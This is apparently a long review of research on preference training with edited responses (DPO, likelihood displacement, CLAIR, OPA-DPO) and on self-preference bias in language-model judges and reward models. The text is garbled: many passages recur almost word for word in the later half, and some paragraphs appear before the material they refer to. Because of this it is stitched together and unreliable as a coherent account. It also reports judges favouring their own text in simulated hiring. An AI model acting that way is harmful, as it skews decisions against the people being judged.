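$$\text{CHES} = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. Two identical responses score zero, which is the highest possible score when the two sums have the same norm. A light edit should therefore be fairly risky by this measure, unless it makes the chosen response longer, which tends to lower the score.

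The researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the collection of other models' responses. Groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. Edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. This result may not apply to edited data, because different models wrote the responses in these pairs and few pairs may have been as alike as an answer and its corrected copy. An earlier project, Smaug, did find that DPO could lose accuracy on pairs with small edit distances, according to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), and added a term to the loss to keep the chosen responses likely.

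Displacement can happen with on-policy pairs too. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model they were training, and labelled refusals as better than harmful answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%. Training on a separate set of responses written by other models and labelled by people caused no such drop. The refusal rate rose when they kept only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores.

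Edits that correct calculations may be especially vulnerable to displacement. Very few answers to a mathematics problem are right, so when the corrected answer loses probability, a wrong one will usually gain it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. A few improbable words can also account for much of the displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and an editor's insertions are likely to include words to which the policy gives low probability.

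Displacement may not be visible early in training. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in models that read images, the probability of chosen responses rose briefly under DPO and then steadily declined. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes the same fall on test data, so displacement is not limited to the training pairs.

### Edits by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, made one of the few direct comparisons between editing an answer and writing a new one. They sampled answers to 32,000 prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4-turbo improve each one while changing as little as possible. In this method, which they named CLAIR, the edit became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. For comparison, they paired Llama's answers with ones that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. They also used two datasets of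 unedited answers. One contained pairs of Llama's own answers, with GPT-4-turbo picking the winner, and the other contained pairs from other models, with winners taken from existing labels.

They also trained with several losses, including APO-zero, which separately raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected response's. This makes displacement less likely. The table shows the change in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored about 41% before this training.

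| Training pairs | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's edit of it | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Llama's answer and a new one by GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| Two answers by Llama | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Two answers by other models | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |

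Training on edits beat training on new answers from the same strong model in every column, by 5.6 to 10.8 points. The prompts were the same, so this is good evidence that editing the policy's answer works better than replacing it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say this is because the policy learns to improve when most of the differences within a pair are improvements, whereas many of the differences are in style or structure when GPT-4-turbo writes from scratch, and the policy can reduce its loss by learning those instead.

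The comparison with Llama's own answers is much less clear. Training on edits gave higher scores with APO-zero, but with DPO it gave much lower scores on the June questions and similar scores on the August ones. Each score is the best of 18 checkpoints from one training run, which favors runs whose scores vary widely. DPO on the edits lowered the June score by an average of 1.68 points across all 18 checkpoints.

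The edits also changed much of the wording. An edit and its original shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two separate answers by Llama and 24% for an answer by Llama and a new one by GPT-4-turbo. In the paper's example, GPT-4-turbo corrected a miscount of Parisian restaurants but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". After DPO on the edits, Llama's answers on another benchmark were 966 characters longer on average, so the policy seems to have learned some of this padding as well.

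### Edits guided by people

A stronger editor brings its own knowledge to an edit, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from editing. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having the policy edit its own answers. Annotators highlighted phrases they disliked in 277 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and marked their reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Pairing each rewrite with the version before it gave 1,303 pairs. Like the revisions Meta collected for Llama 3, these rewrites are still off-policy for an ordinary prompt.

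The researchers compared the trained models using Elo scores, which rise as a model wins more comparisons. Four people evaluated 263 comparisons, and an automatic judge evaluated 2,898.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from people | Elo from the automatic judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two unedited answers, ranked by people | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
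| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each step, reduced to the same number of pairs | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each step, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

In the human comparisons, the stepwise pairs lead the unedited ones by 169 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The differences among the last three rows could easily be chance. Collecting the edits added little time. Annotators took 455 seconds to mark up and rank two answers, against 419 seconds only to rank them.

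These runs differed in fine-tuning and loss as well as in editing. The models trained on edits first had ordinary fine-tuning on the final rewrites, while the model trained on unedited pairs did not. Fine-tuning alone brought no improvement, but it may have prepared the policy to learn from the pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues also tried several losses and kept the one that worked best on validation data. For the edits this was APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more. Plain DPO worked best for the unedited pairs, but on the stepwise edits it sometimes made the model's output degenerate completely.

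APO-down lowered the score on both versions of MixEval-Hard when used with GPT-4-turbo's edits. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend it when the chosen responses are no better than what the policy already writes. That might explain the difference, since a policy fine-tuned on its own rewrites may already produce responses about as good as those rewrites.

Translation companies have long had translators correct machine output before publication. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used such corrections as preference data, with the corrected translation as the chosen response and the machine's version as the rejected one. The data contained 7,000 pairs for English to German and 9,290 for English to Russian, although editors had left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. Other systems had produced the machine translations,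 so both texts in each pair were off-policy for Tower-Base, the model being trained.

Their main loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever-growing one. An automatic measure of translation quality, XCOMET-XXL, gave these scores out of 100:

| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected translations | 97.01 | 93.55 |
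| IPO alone | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |

Berger and colleagues also checked how the probabilities of the German translations changed. Fine-tuning on the corrected versions made the uncorrected ones more likely too, although the model never trained on them. IPO alone made both less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Fine-tuning followed by IPO made the corrected versions more likely, while the uncorrected ones stayed about as likely as before or became less likely.

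The Russian results show that a preference loss may do little when the policy starts too far from the edited responses. Before training, Tower-Base often translated the instruction into Russian and ignored the text it was supposed to translate. IPO taught it to favour corrected translations over uncorrected ones, but its score stayed low until fine-tuning taught it the task.

### Fine-tuning on the edits first

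Yang and colleagues used the same order of training in *On-Policy Alignment DPO* (OPA-DPO), a method for models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, described a set of images, and GPT-4V corrected any false statements with minimal changes. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on the corrected answers and on reference answers from an existing dataset, then applied an extended form of DPO. One extra term in the loss helps keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely, and another encourages the model to use the image.

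They describe the first step as making the edits on-policy, meaning that the policy gives them a high enough probability. Fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to produce the edits, but they are still off-policy in the usual sense because they were not sampled from it.

The next table gives the share of image descriptions on the AMBER benchmark that contained a hallucination, meaning something not in the image. Each trained model used 4,800 examples.

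| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| Extended DPO alone | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then extended DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with extended DPO alone. The pattern was similar with 2,400 examples, where the smaller model's rate was 15.1% with fine-tuning and 26.8% without it. Yang and colleagues also took 200 responses that GPT-4V had changed substantially and found that DPO without fine-tuning hardly affected how likely the policy was to write them, which supports the explanation.

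A model can also hallucinate less by mentioning fewer things. The smaller model's descriptions covered 51.6% of the objects in the images before training and 47.9% after the full method. Extended DPO alone reduced coverage almost as much, to 48.0%, so lower coverage cannot explain why the full method did so much better than extended DPO.

The ablation does not isolate closeness to the policy as the cause, because fine-tuning also gave the model two extra passes through the data and direct practice on good reference answers. A control with the same amount of fine-tuning on other good answers, without the edits, would help separate these effects. The method's advantage over earlier ones is also suggestive at best. In the same tests, a model that other researchers had trained with DPO on corrected answers hallucinated in 35.6% of descriptions, no better than the untrained model, and one trained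 against injected hallucinations did so in 34.3%. A model trained on pairs of its own answers hallucinated in 16.2%. But these three models differed in amount of data and training method as well as in who wrote the responses.

### When text from other models works better

Off-policy pairs sometimes train a model better than on-policy pairs, so distance from the policy isn't the only thing that matters. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a lightly tuned version of Mistral 7B on pairs of its own answers and on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model. Qwen's answers, which had far higher reward scores, gave clearly better results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had already been trained extensively, the models' own answers worked better.

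To study the trade-off, the researchers measured quality with a reward model and closeness with a *consistency weight*:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability the policy gives to tokens it samples itself. The weight is therefore close to 1 for text that resembles the policy's own output and lower for text the policy is unlikely to produce.

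They then looked for text that scored well on both measures. In one method, Qwen wrote the first two to eight tokens of an answer and the policy wrote the rest. Even a short opening can change the answer considerably. For example, when a prompt asked for a specific event, Gemma on its own declined to answer, but it gave a detailed account when the answer began "A few years ago". In the other method, the policy rewrote a complete answer by Qwen in its own style. Here the policy is the editor, which reverses the usual arrangement, but this method is the closest in the study to training on edited text. The table shows the results for Gemma with DPO.

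| Source of the training answers | Reward score | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| Opening by Qwen, rest by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

The rewritten answers matched Qwen's in reward score but were only somewhat closer to the policy than Qwen's were, and training Gemma on them worked about as well as training it on its own answers. The continued answers kept most of the quality, were almost as close to the policy as Gemma's own, and gave the best result. However, Wang and colleagues tuned the prefix length and learning rate for this method but used recommended settings for on-policy training, which may account for part of the gain.

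Training with WPO instead of plain DPO put the rewritten answers ahead of the continued ones on AlpacaEval 2, 75.7% to 73.1%, though they remained behind on Arena-Hard. WPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on the probability the policy assigns to the responses, which is similar to importance weighting but milder. WPO worked badly for Llama-3, whose AlpacaEval 2 score with continued answers was 37.4%, compared with 50.6% under plain DPO.

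The better source also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on either its own answers (on-policy) or UltraFeedback's (off-policy), and used the same reward model to choose the winners. On-policy training did better by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on coding, while off-policy training did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Overall the two were nearly equal, with win rates of 27.3% and 27.9%. An even mixture with the same total number of pairs reached 29.4%.

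Li and Khashabi also tried training on only part of the off-policy data. Choosing the pairs with the highest reward scores usually worked better than choosing those with the highest probability under the policy, the largest quality gap or the least similar responses. This suggests that quality matters more than closeness to the policy, although their measure of closeness summed log-probabilities over each response and so favoured short ones. The data contained no edits, and they warn that other training settings might change the results.

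The kind of data that helps a policy most can change during training. Sun and colleagues found that off-policy pairs helped Zephyr more than on-policy ones, but they also gave each model a second round of training. Zephyr's win rate rose from 8.1% to 20.8% after a first round on other models' answers. A second round raised it to 23.8% with other models' answers and to 33.3% with Zephyr's own. Llama-3 did better with its own answers in both rounds, while Phi-2, a smaller model, did better with other models' answers in both.

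Sun and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which a weak policy first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and a stronger one then needs high-quality examples to refine what it does. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the answers, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, Llama-3's answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on UltraFeedback.

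They also propose a simple test for choosing the source. A preference model compares the policy's answers with the off-policy ones, and developers train on whichever set wins more often. In DPO experiments with five models, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. But it measures only quality, so it would probably have favored GPT-4-turbo's new answers for training Llama-3, even though training on them made Llama worse in experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

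### Weighing quality against distance

Most of these results make sense if training on a response helps more when the response is much better than the policy's current answers, and does more harm when the policy is unlikely to produce it. For Zephyr and the lightly tuned Mistral, other models' answers were a large improvement, so the benefit outweighed the harm. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the improvement was small or negative. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that a weaker model wrote about 80% of the winning answers in the UltraFeedback data they used. An edit can offer a better balance than another model's answer or the policy's own, because it improves the answer while keeping part of the policy's text. Fine-tuning on the edits first reduces the harm further by making the policy more likely to produce them.

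The difference between the two responses in a pair also matters, and a useful edit makes a clear improvement while changing little else. The pairs of refusals were entirely on-policy, but one refusal was hardly better than the other, so training on them could improve little and still shifted probability towards harmful answers. GPT-4-turbo's new answers were much better than Llama's but differed from them in too many irrelevant ways.

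None of these studies tests that account directly. A direct test would train the policy, with the same loss each time, on several wordings of the same correction that are equally good but differ in how likely they are under the policy. In the existing comparisons, the editor's ability, the size of the edit, the loss and the amount of prior fine-tuning often change together. The studies also measure distance differently, including by edit distance, shared tokens, internal vectors and average token probability, and a pair can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

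AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the CLAIR edits, so a policy that learned to write more like it might win comparisons for that reason alone. The CLAIR results show no clear sign of this. On AlpacaEval 2, the best model trained on edits gained 5.1 points, while the best one trained on Llama's own answers gained 7.6. MixEval-Hard is less exposed to the problem because it compares answers with known solutions, although it also uses a language model to decide whether they match.

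The comparison between DeepSeek and Llama was the only one in which both judges favoured their own edits, by 9 and 6 points. When the researchers used human annotators' choices as the standard for the new summaries, they found no statistically significant self-preference between models, though the sample was small. One estimate was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

Judges' preference for their own text over human text could still affect real decisions. In simulated hiring rounds, a judge picked four finalists from ten summaries, five written by humans and five by the judge itself. Averaged across three judges, the judge's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked than the human ones, depending on the occupation.

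Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' unedited answers to 977 prompts. Different reward models score on different scales, so the team converted the scores to rankings and compared how highly each group of reward models ranked each language model.

Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Qwen did the same for Qwen's answers. Reward models built on Tulu favoured answers from models in the Tulu lineage. These preferences were small but statistically significant. Differences in answer quality can't explain them, because every group of reward models scored the same answers.

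The training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes some of Tulu's own responses, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did. But the preference for the base model's answers remained in comparisons between reward models trained on the same data.

This bias should matter little in best-of-N, where every candidate comes from the same policy and gets roughly the same boost to its score. It matters more when a reward model compares an original answer with another model's edit. If the reward model and the editor share a base model, the edit may get a boost that the original doesn't.

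### A shared taste for model-written text

A *crossed design* separates self-preference from a general liking for certain text by having several models judge the same texts, including their own. Suppose judge A picks model A's text over a human's 80% of the time and model B's text over a human's 70% of the time. For judge B, the rates are 75% for A's text and 65% for B's. Both judges find A's text more appealing, picking it ten points more often than B's, although judge A's results alone could be mistaken for self-preference. On average, the judges pick their own text 72.5% of the time and the other model's text equally often, so the example shows no overall self-preference.

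A test that compared only GPT-4's own choices with people's would have made this look like a huge self-preference.

The analysis would have detected an own-text effect of five points 97% of the time, but it can't rule out one of three or four points. The order of the descriptions also strongly influenced the results. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when it made the same choice in both orders. On average across the four cases that could be checked, position had about as much influence when judges scored their own text as when they scored another model's.

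All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and every choice was between a model's text and a person's, so the result may not hold for current models or for choices between two models' texts. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question is relevant to its business.

An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues gave a different result. Four models answered questions using two passages, one from a search and one that a model had written. By Żatuchin's calculation, the models relied on their own passages 14.8 points more than on the other models' passages. But a model's own passage usually repeats what the model already treats as true, so the effect may come from agreement about facts rather than a preference for a style. Likewise, a model that introduces a factual mistake while editing may accept it when judging, because it still treats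 the mistake as true.

This method shows how LongCat judges other models' answers, but not how other judges rate LongCat's. If LongCat's style appeals to every judge, it will count that appeal as self-preference. The crossed design avoids this problem.

The quality scores are imperfect too. Human experts and the automatic method agreed on whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of cases, though the team had deliberately chosen hard ones. Google's Gemini also helped set the quality scores, and both of the Google Gemma models tested were among the eight models that favoured themselves. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, some of the "equal" answers from other models were really better, and Gemma's bias would look larger than it is.

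Yang and colleagues also had the judge pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average for judges whose bias was large.

### Checking against a known answer

Researchers can also compare a judge's choices with *gold judgments*, which are verdicts from people or an automatic check that the researchers trust more than the judge. A judge's preference for its own answer is justified when that answer is correct and the other model's is wrong. Żatuchin's review of earlier research describes an experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues on tasks with checkable answers, in which most of the self-preference of strong judges was justified.

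A strict comparison model could hide a real reluctance to accept edits. Guey and Bougault say effects smaller than about 13 points remain possible. They used mid-tier models because the best ones made too few mistakes on these tasks.

In 38 of 39 rejections, the writer's stated reason was a supposed flaw in the edit. In the other, it was a preference for the original. Some of the rejections may have been right. In one case, the edit added a required name to a limerick but broke its rhyme scheme, which the program did not check.

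When an edit clearly fixes something that a program can check, a judge's taste has little effect on the rating. Most preference data involves looser questions about which answer is clearer or more helpful, and the finding may not carry over to those.

### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Some experiments test the effect of authorship by changing only the label on a text. In a pilot, Guey and Bougault labelled a draft as either the judge's own or another AI model's. The judges accepted 44.3% of good edits when the draft was labelled as their own and 43.5% when it was labelled as another model's.

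## Do judges favour text that they or a related model wrote?

Some judges favour their own text, but others choose it less often than comparable text from other sources. Much of what looks like self-preference is a preference for model-written text in general. This matters for edited data because the same model often both edits and judges. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, made the CLAIR edits and was the judge for AlpacaEval 2.

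If an edit makes an answer 0.3 points better on a ten-point scale, and the judge adds 0.4 points because the new wording resembles its own, the measured gain is 0.7 points. A neutral judge would measure only 0.3. Rewording alone sometimes raises a reward model's score, so an edited answer may score higher without being any better.

### Rewritten résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés written by people before language models became common. In the main experiment, nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one of 30 to 80 words. Then, as the judge, each model chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

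In a second experiment, the models were instead told to edit the human-written summary, improving the wording while keeping every claim, job title and date. This is closer to the editing in preference datasets, but a person wrote the original text, and none of the text was a chatbot's answer to a user.

Xu and colleagues define the bias as the probability that a judge picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other one. A bias of 82 points means the judge picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. The table shows the bias after controls for quality. The values in the last column come from applying the researchers' formula to the regression coefficients they report for edited summaries.

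| Judge | Bias towards its new summary (points) | Bias towards its edit of the human summary (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The 67% to 82% range that the researchers highlight comes from summaries the models wrote from scratch. Every judge that favoured its own new summaries showed a smaller bias towards its own edits, but the larger models still strongly favoured their edits over the originals.

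The models' summaries may have been better, which would justify some of this preference. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words. The quality controls covered length, word complexity, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé, but a summary can be clearer in ways that none of these measure.

A small check with human annotators supports the claim of bias. For three of the judges, annotators compared human summaries with new ones by the judge, without knowing who had written which. Each judge consistently chose its own summary, even where the annotators thought the human one was better.

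Even so, comparing a model's text with a person's can't show whether the judge prefers its own writing or any model's writing. GPT-4o might have picked DeepSeek's summary over the human one just as often. Xu and colleagues therefore also had three of the judges compare their own summaries with another model's. In the next table, a positive number means the judge favoured its own.

| Judge | Other writer | New summaries (points) | Edited summaries (points) |
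|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +12 | +23 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | −21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | −3 | +33 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | +5 | −25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | +16 | +9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | +2 | +6 |

With edited summaries, the two judges in a pair usually favoured the same model's edits. DeepSeek and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's edits to GPT-4o's, and Llama and GPT-4o both preferred Llama's to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek and Llama were the only pair in which each judge favoured its own edits, by 9 and 6 points. When the researchers used human annotators' choices as the standard for the new summaries, they found no statistically significant self-preference between models, but the sample was small. One estimate was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

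Judges' preference for their own text over human text could still affect real decisions. In simulated hiring rounds, a judge picked four finalists from ten summaries, five written by people and five by the judge itself. Averaged across three judges, a judge's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked than the human ones, depending on the occupation.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the bias for new summaries. Telling the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé lowered the bias from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models, which had little or no bias, lowered it to 30, 23 and 29 points respectively.

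The drop in bias is weak evidence that the vote works, because two voters who flipped coins would halve any preference the main judge had, justified or not. They would cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 41, but they would also cut a judge's accuracy from 90% to 70%. A fairer test would also report how often the vote picked the better summary.

### When the judge also wrote the test

A model can have an advantage as a judge even when it wrote both texts it compares. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about the same source document. One conversation in each pair had a flaw in one turn, such as an invented answer or a needless refusal. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw from a list of seven.

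GPT-5.5 wrote all the conversations in the main test of 652 pairs. It ranked 2nd among the judges, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th. Opus 4.7 then wrote a smaller set from the same pool of documents, which gave 107 usable pairs. On these, GPT-5.5 fell to 7th and Opus 4.7 rose to 3rd. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither set, came 1st on both. Excluding the two writers, the judges ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

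Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the model more likely applies the same idea of a flaw when it writes and when it judges. For example, it may distinguish evasive answers from badly organised ones by the same standard both times. A judge that simply liked its own style would like both conversations in a pair.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. In the main test, the judges in 3rd and 7th place were only 53 rating points apart, and each rating had a margin of error of about 50 points, so a small change could move a judge several places. Opus 4.7's rise from 11th to 3rd is harder to explain by chance. GPT-5.5 also seems to have kept checking the pairs when Opus 4.7 wrote them, which may have preserved some of its advantage.

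The same could happen with errors that an editor inserts. GPT-4o altered the chat answers in RM-Bench, so as a judge it might find those errors more easily than another equally skilled judge would. Its accuracy on them would then be a poor guide to how well it catches errors that other models make naturally.

### Reward models and their base models

Reward models show a mild version of self-preference. Malik and colleagues had reward models score the unedited answers that eight language models gave to 977 prompts. Different reward models score on different scales, so they converted the scores to rankings and compared how highly each group of reward models ranked each language model.

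Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Qwen did the same for Qwen's answers. Reward models built on Tulu favoured answers from models in the Tulu lineage. These preferences were small but statistically significant. Differences in answer quality can't explain them, because every group of reward models scored the same answers.

Training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes some of Tulu's own responses, ranked Tulu's answers higher than models trained on the Skywork data did. But reward models still favoured the base model's answers when the team compared only models trained on the same data.

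This kind of bias should matter little in best-of-N, because every candidate comes from the same policy and gets roughly the same bonus. It matters more when a reward model compares an original answer with another model's edit. If the reward model and the editor share a base model, the edit may get a bonus that the original doesn't.

### A shared taste for model-written text

In a *crossed design*, several models judge the same set of texts, including their own, which separates self-preference from a general preference for certain text. Suppose judge A picks model A's text over a human's 80% of the time and model B's text over a human's 70% of the time, while judge B picks them 75% and 65% of the time. Both judges favour A's text by ten points, and on average the judges pick their own text as often as the other model's, 72.5% of the time. Judge A's higher rate for its own text therefore reflects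 a general preference for A's text, not self-preference.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this reasoning to data that Laurito and colleagues had published in 2025. People and five language models had each described the same products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between a human description and a model's. If *y* is the share of choices in which judge *j* picked the text by writer *i*, the analysis fits

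$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall level, *a* is how highly all the judges score a writer's text, *b* is how highly a judge scores model-written text in general, and *e* is the remaining error. The term in square brackets is 1 when a judge scores its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra score a judge gives its own text.

The estimate of γ was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for paper abstracts and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see how easily chance could produce an estimate this large, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning which judge counted as each writer's own model. Seventeen of them gave a result at least as large.

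The judges' shared taste was far stronger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Comparing only GPT-4's choices with people's would have made this shared taste look like a large self-preference.

The analysis would have detected an own-text effect of five points 97% of the time, but it can't rule out an effect of three or four points. The order of the descriptions also strongly influenced choices. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when it made the same choice in both orders. In the four cases where the data allow a check, position had on average about as much influence when judges scored their own text as when they scored another model's.

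All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and every choice was between a model's text and a person's, so the result may not hold for current models or for choices between two models' texts. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question is relevant to its business.

An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues gave a different result. Four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. Żatuchin calculated that the models favoured their own passages 14.8 points more than they favoured the other models' passages. But a model's own passage usually makes the claims the model would make anyway, so the effect may come from agreement about facts rather than a preference for style. Likewise, a model that introduces a factual mistake when editing could accept that mistake when judging.

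### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to separate bias from quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of ten, and the team treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

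Each of the 20 models then judged pairs made of its own answer and an equally good one from another model. The team counted how often it chose its own answer in both possible orders, which prevents a habit of picking the first answer from looking like self-preference. For comparison, they measured how often the same judge chose a particular answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. The bias is the difference between these two rates:

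$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{others}}$$

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and the remaining three showed no statistically significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for the baseline, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

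A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.1 points, but it chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and the baseline was just as low. It hardly ever made a consistent choice, so the test showed little about its preferences.

The baseline also lacks other judges' ratings of LongCat's answers. It shows only how LongCat judges other models' answers. If every judge likes LongCat's style, the method will count that as self-preference, a problem the crossed design avoids.

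The quality scores are imperfect too. In 79.8% of cases, human experts agreed with the automatic method on whether two answers were equally good, though the team had deliberately chosen hard cases. Google's Gemini helped set the scores, and two of the tested models were Google's Gemma models. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, some of the "equal" answers from other models were really better. A Gemma judge would then have had good reason to choose those answers, and its measured bias would be smaller than its real bias. Both Gemma models were still among the eight that favoured themselves.

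Yang and colleagues also had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority choice. This method reduced the bias by 31.5% on average for judges with a large bias.

### Checking against a known answer

Researchers can also compare a judge's choices with *gold judgments*, which are verdicts from people or an automatic check that the researchers trust more than the judge. A judge that picks its own correct answer over another model's wrong one has chosen correctly. According to Żatuchin's review of earlier research, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that most of the self-preference of strong judges was justified in this way on tasks with checkable answers.

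Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether a model was less willing than other models to accept a correction to its own draft. The drafts answered prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. For each draft that broke an instruction, the researchers found a small edit that fixed the mistake without breaking any other instruction.

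The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation. The researchers told neither model that the edit had passed the check. Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7). There was therefore no sign that models favoured their own drafts.

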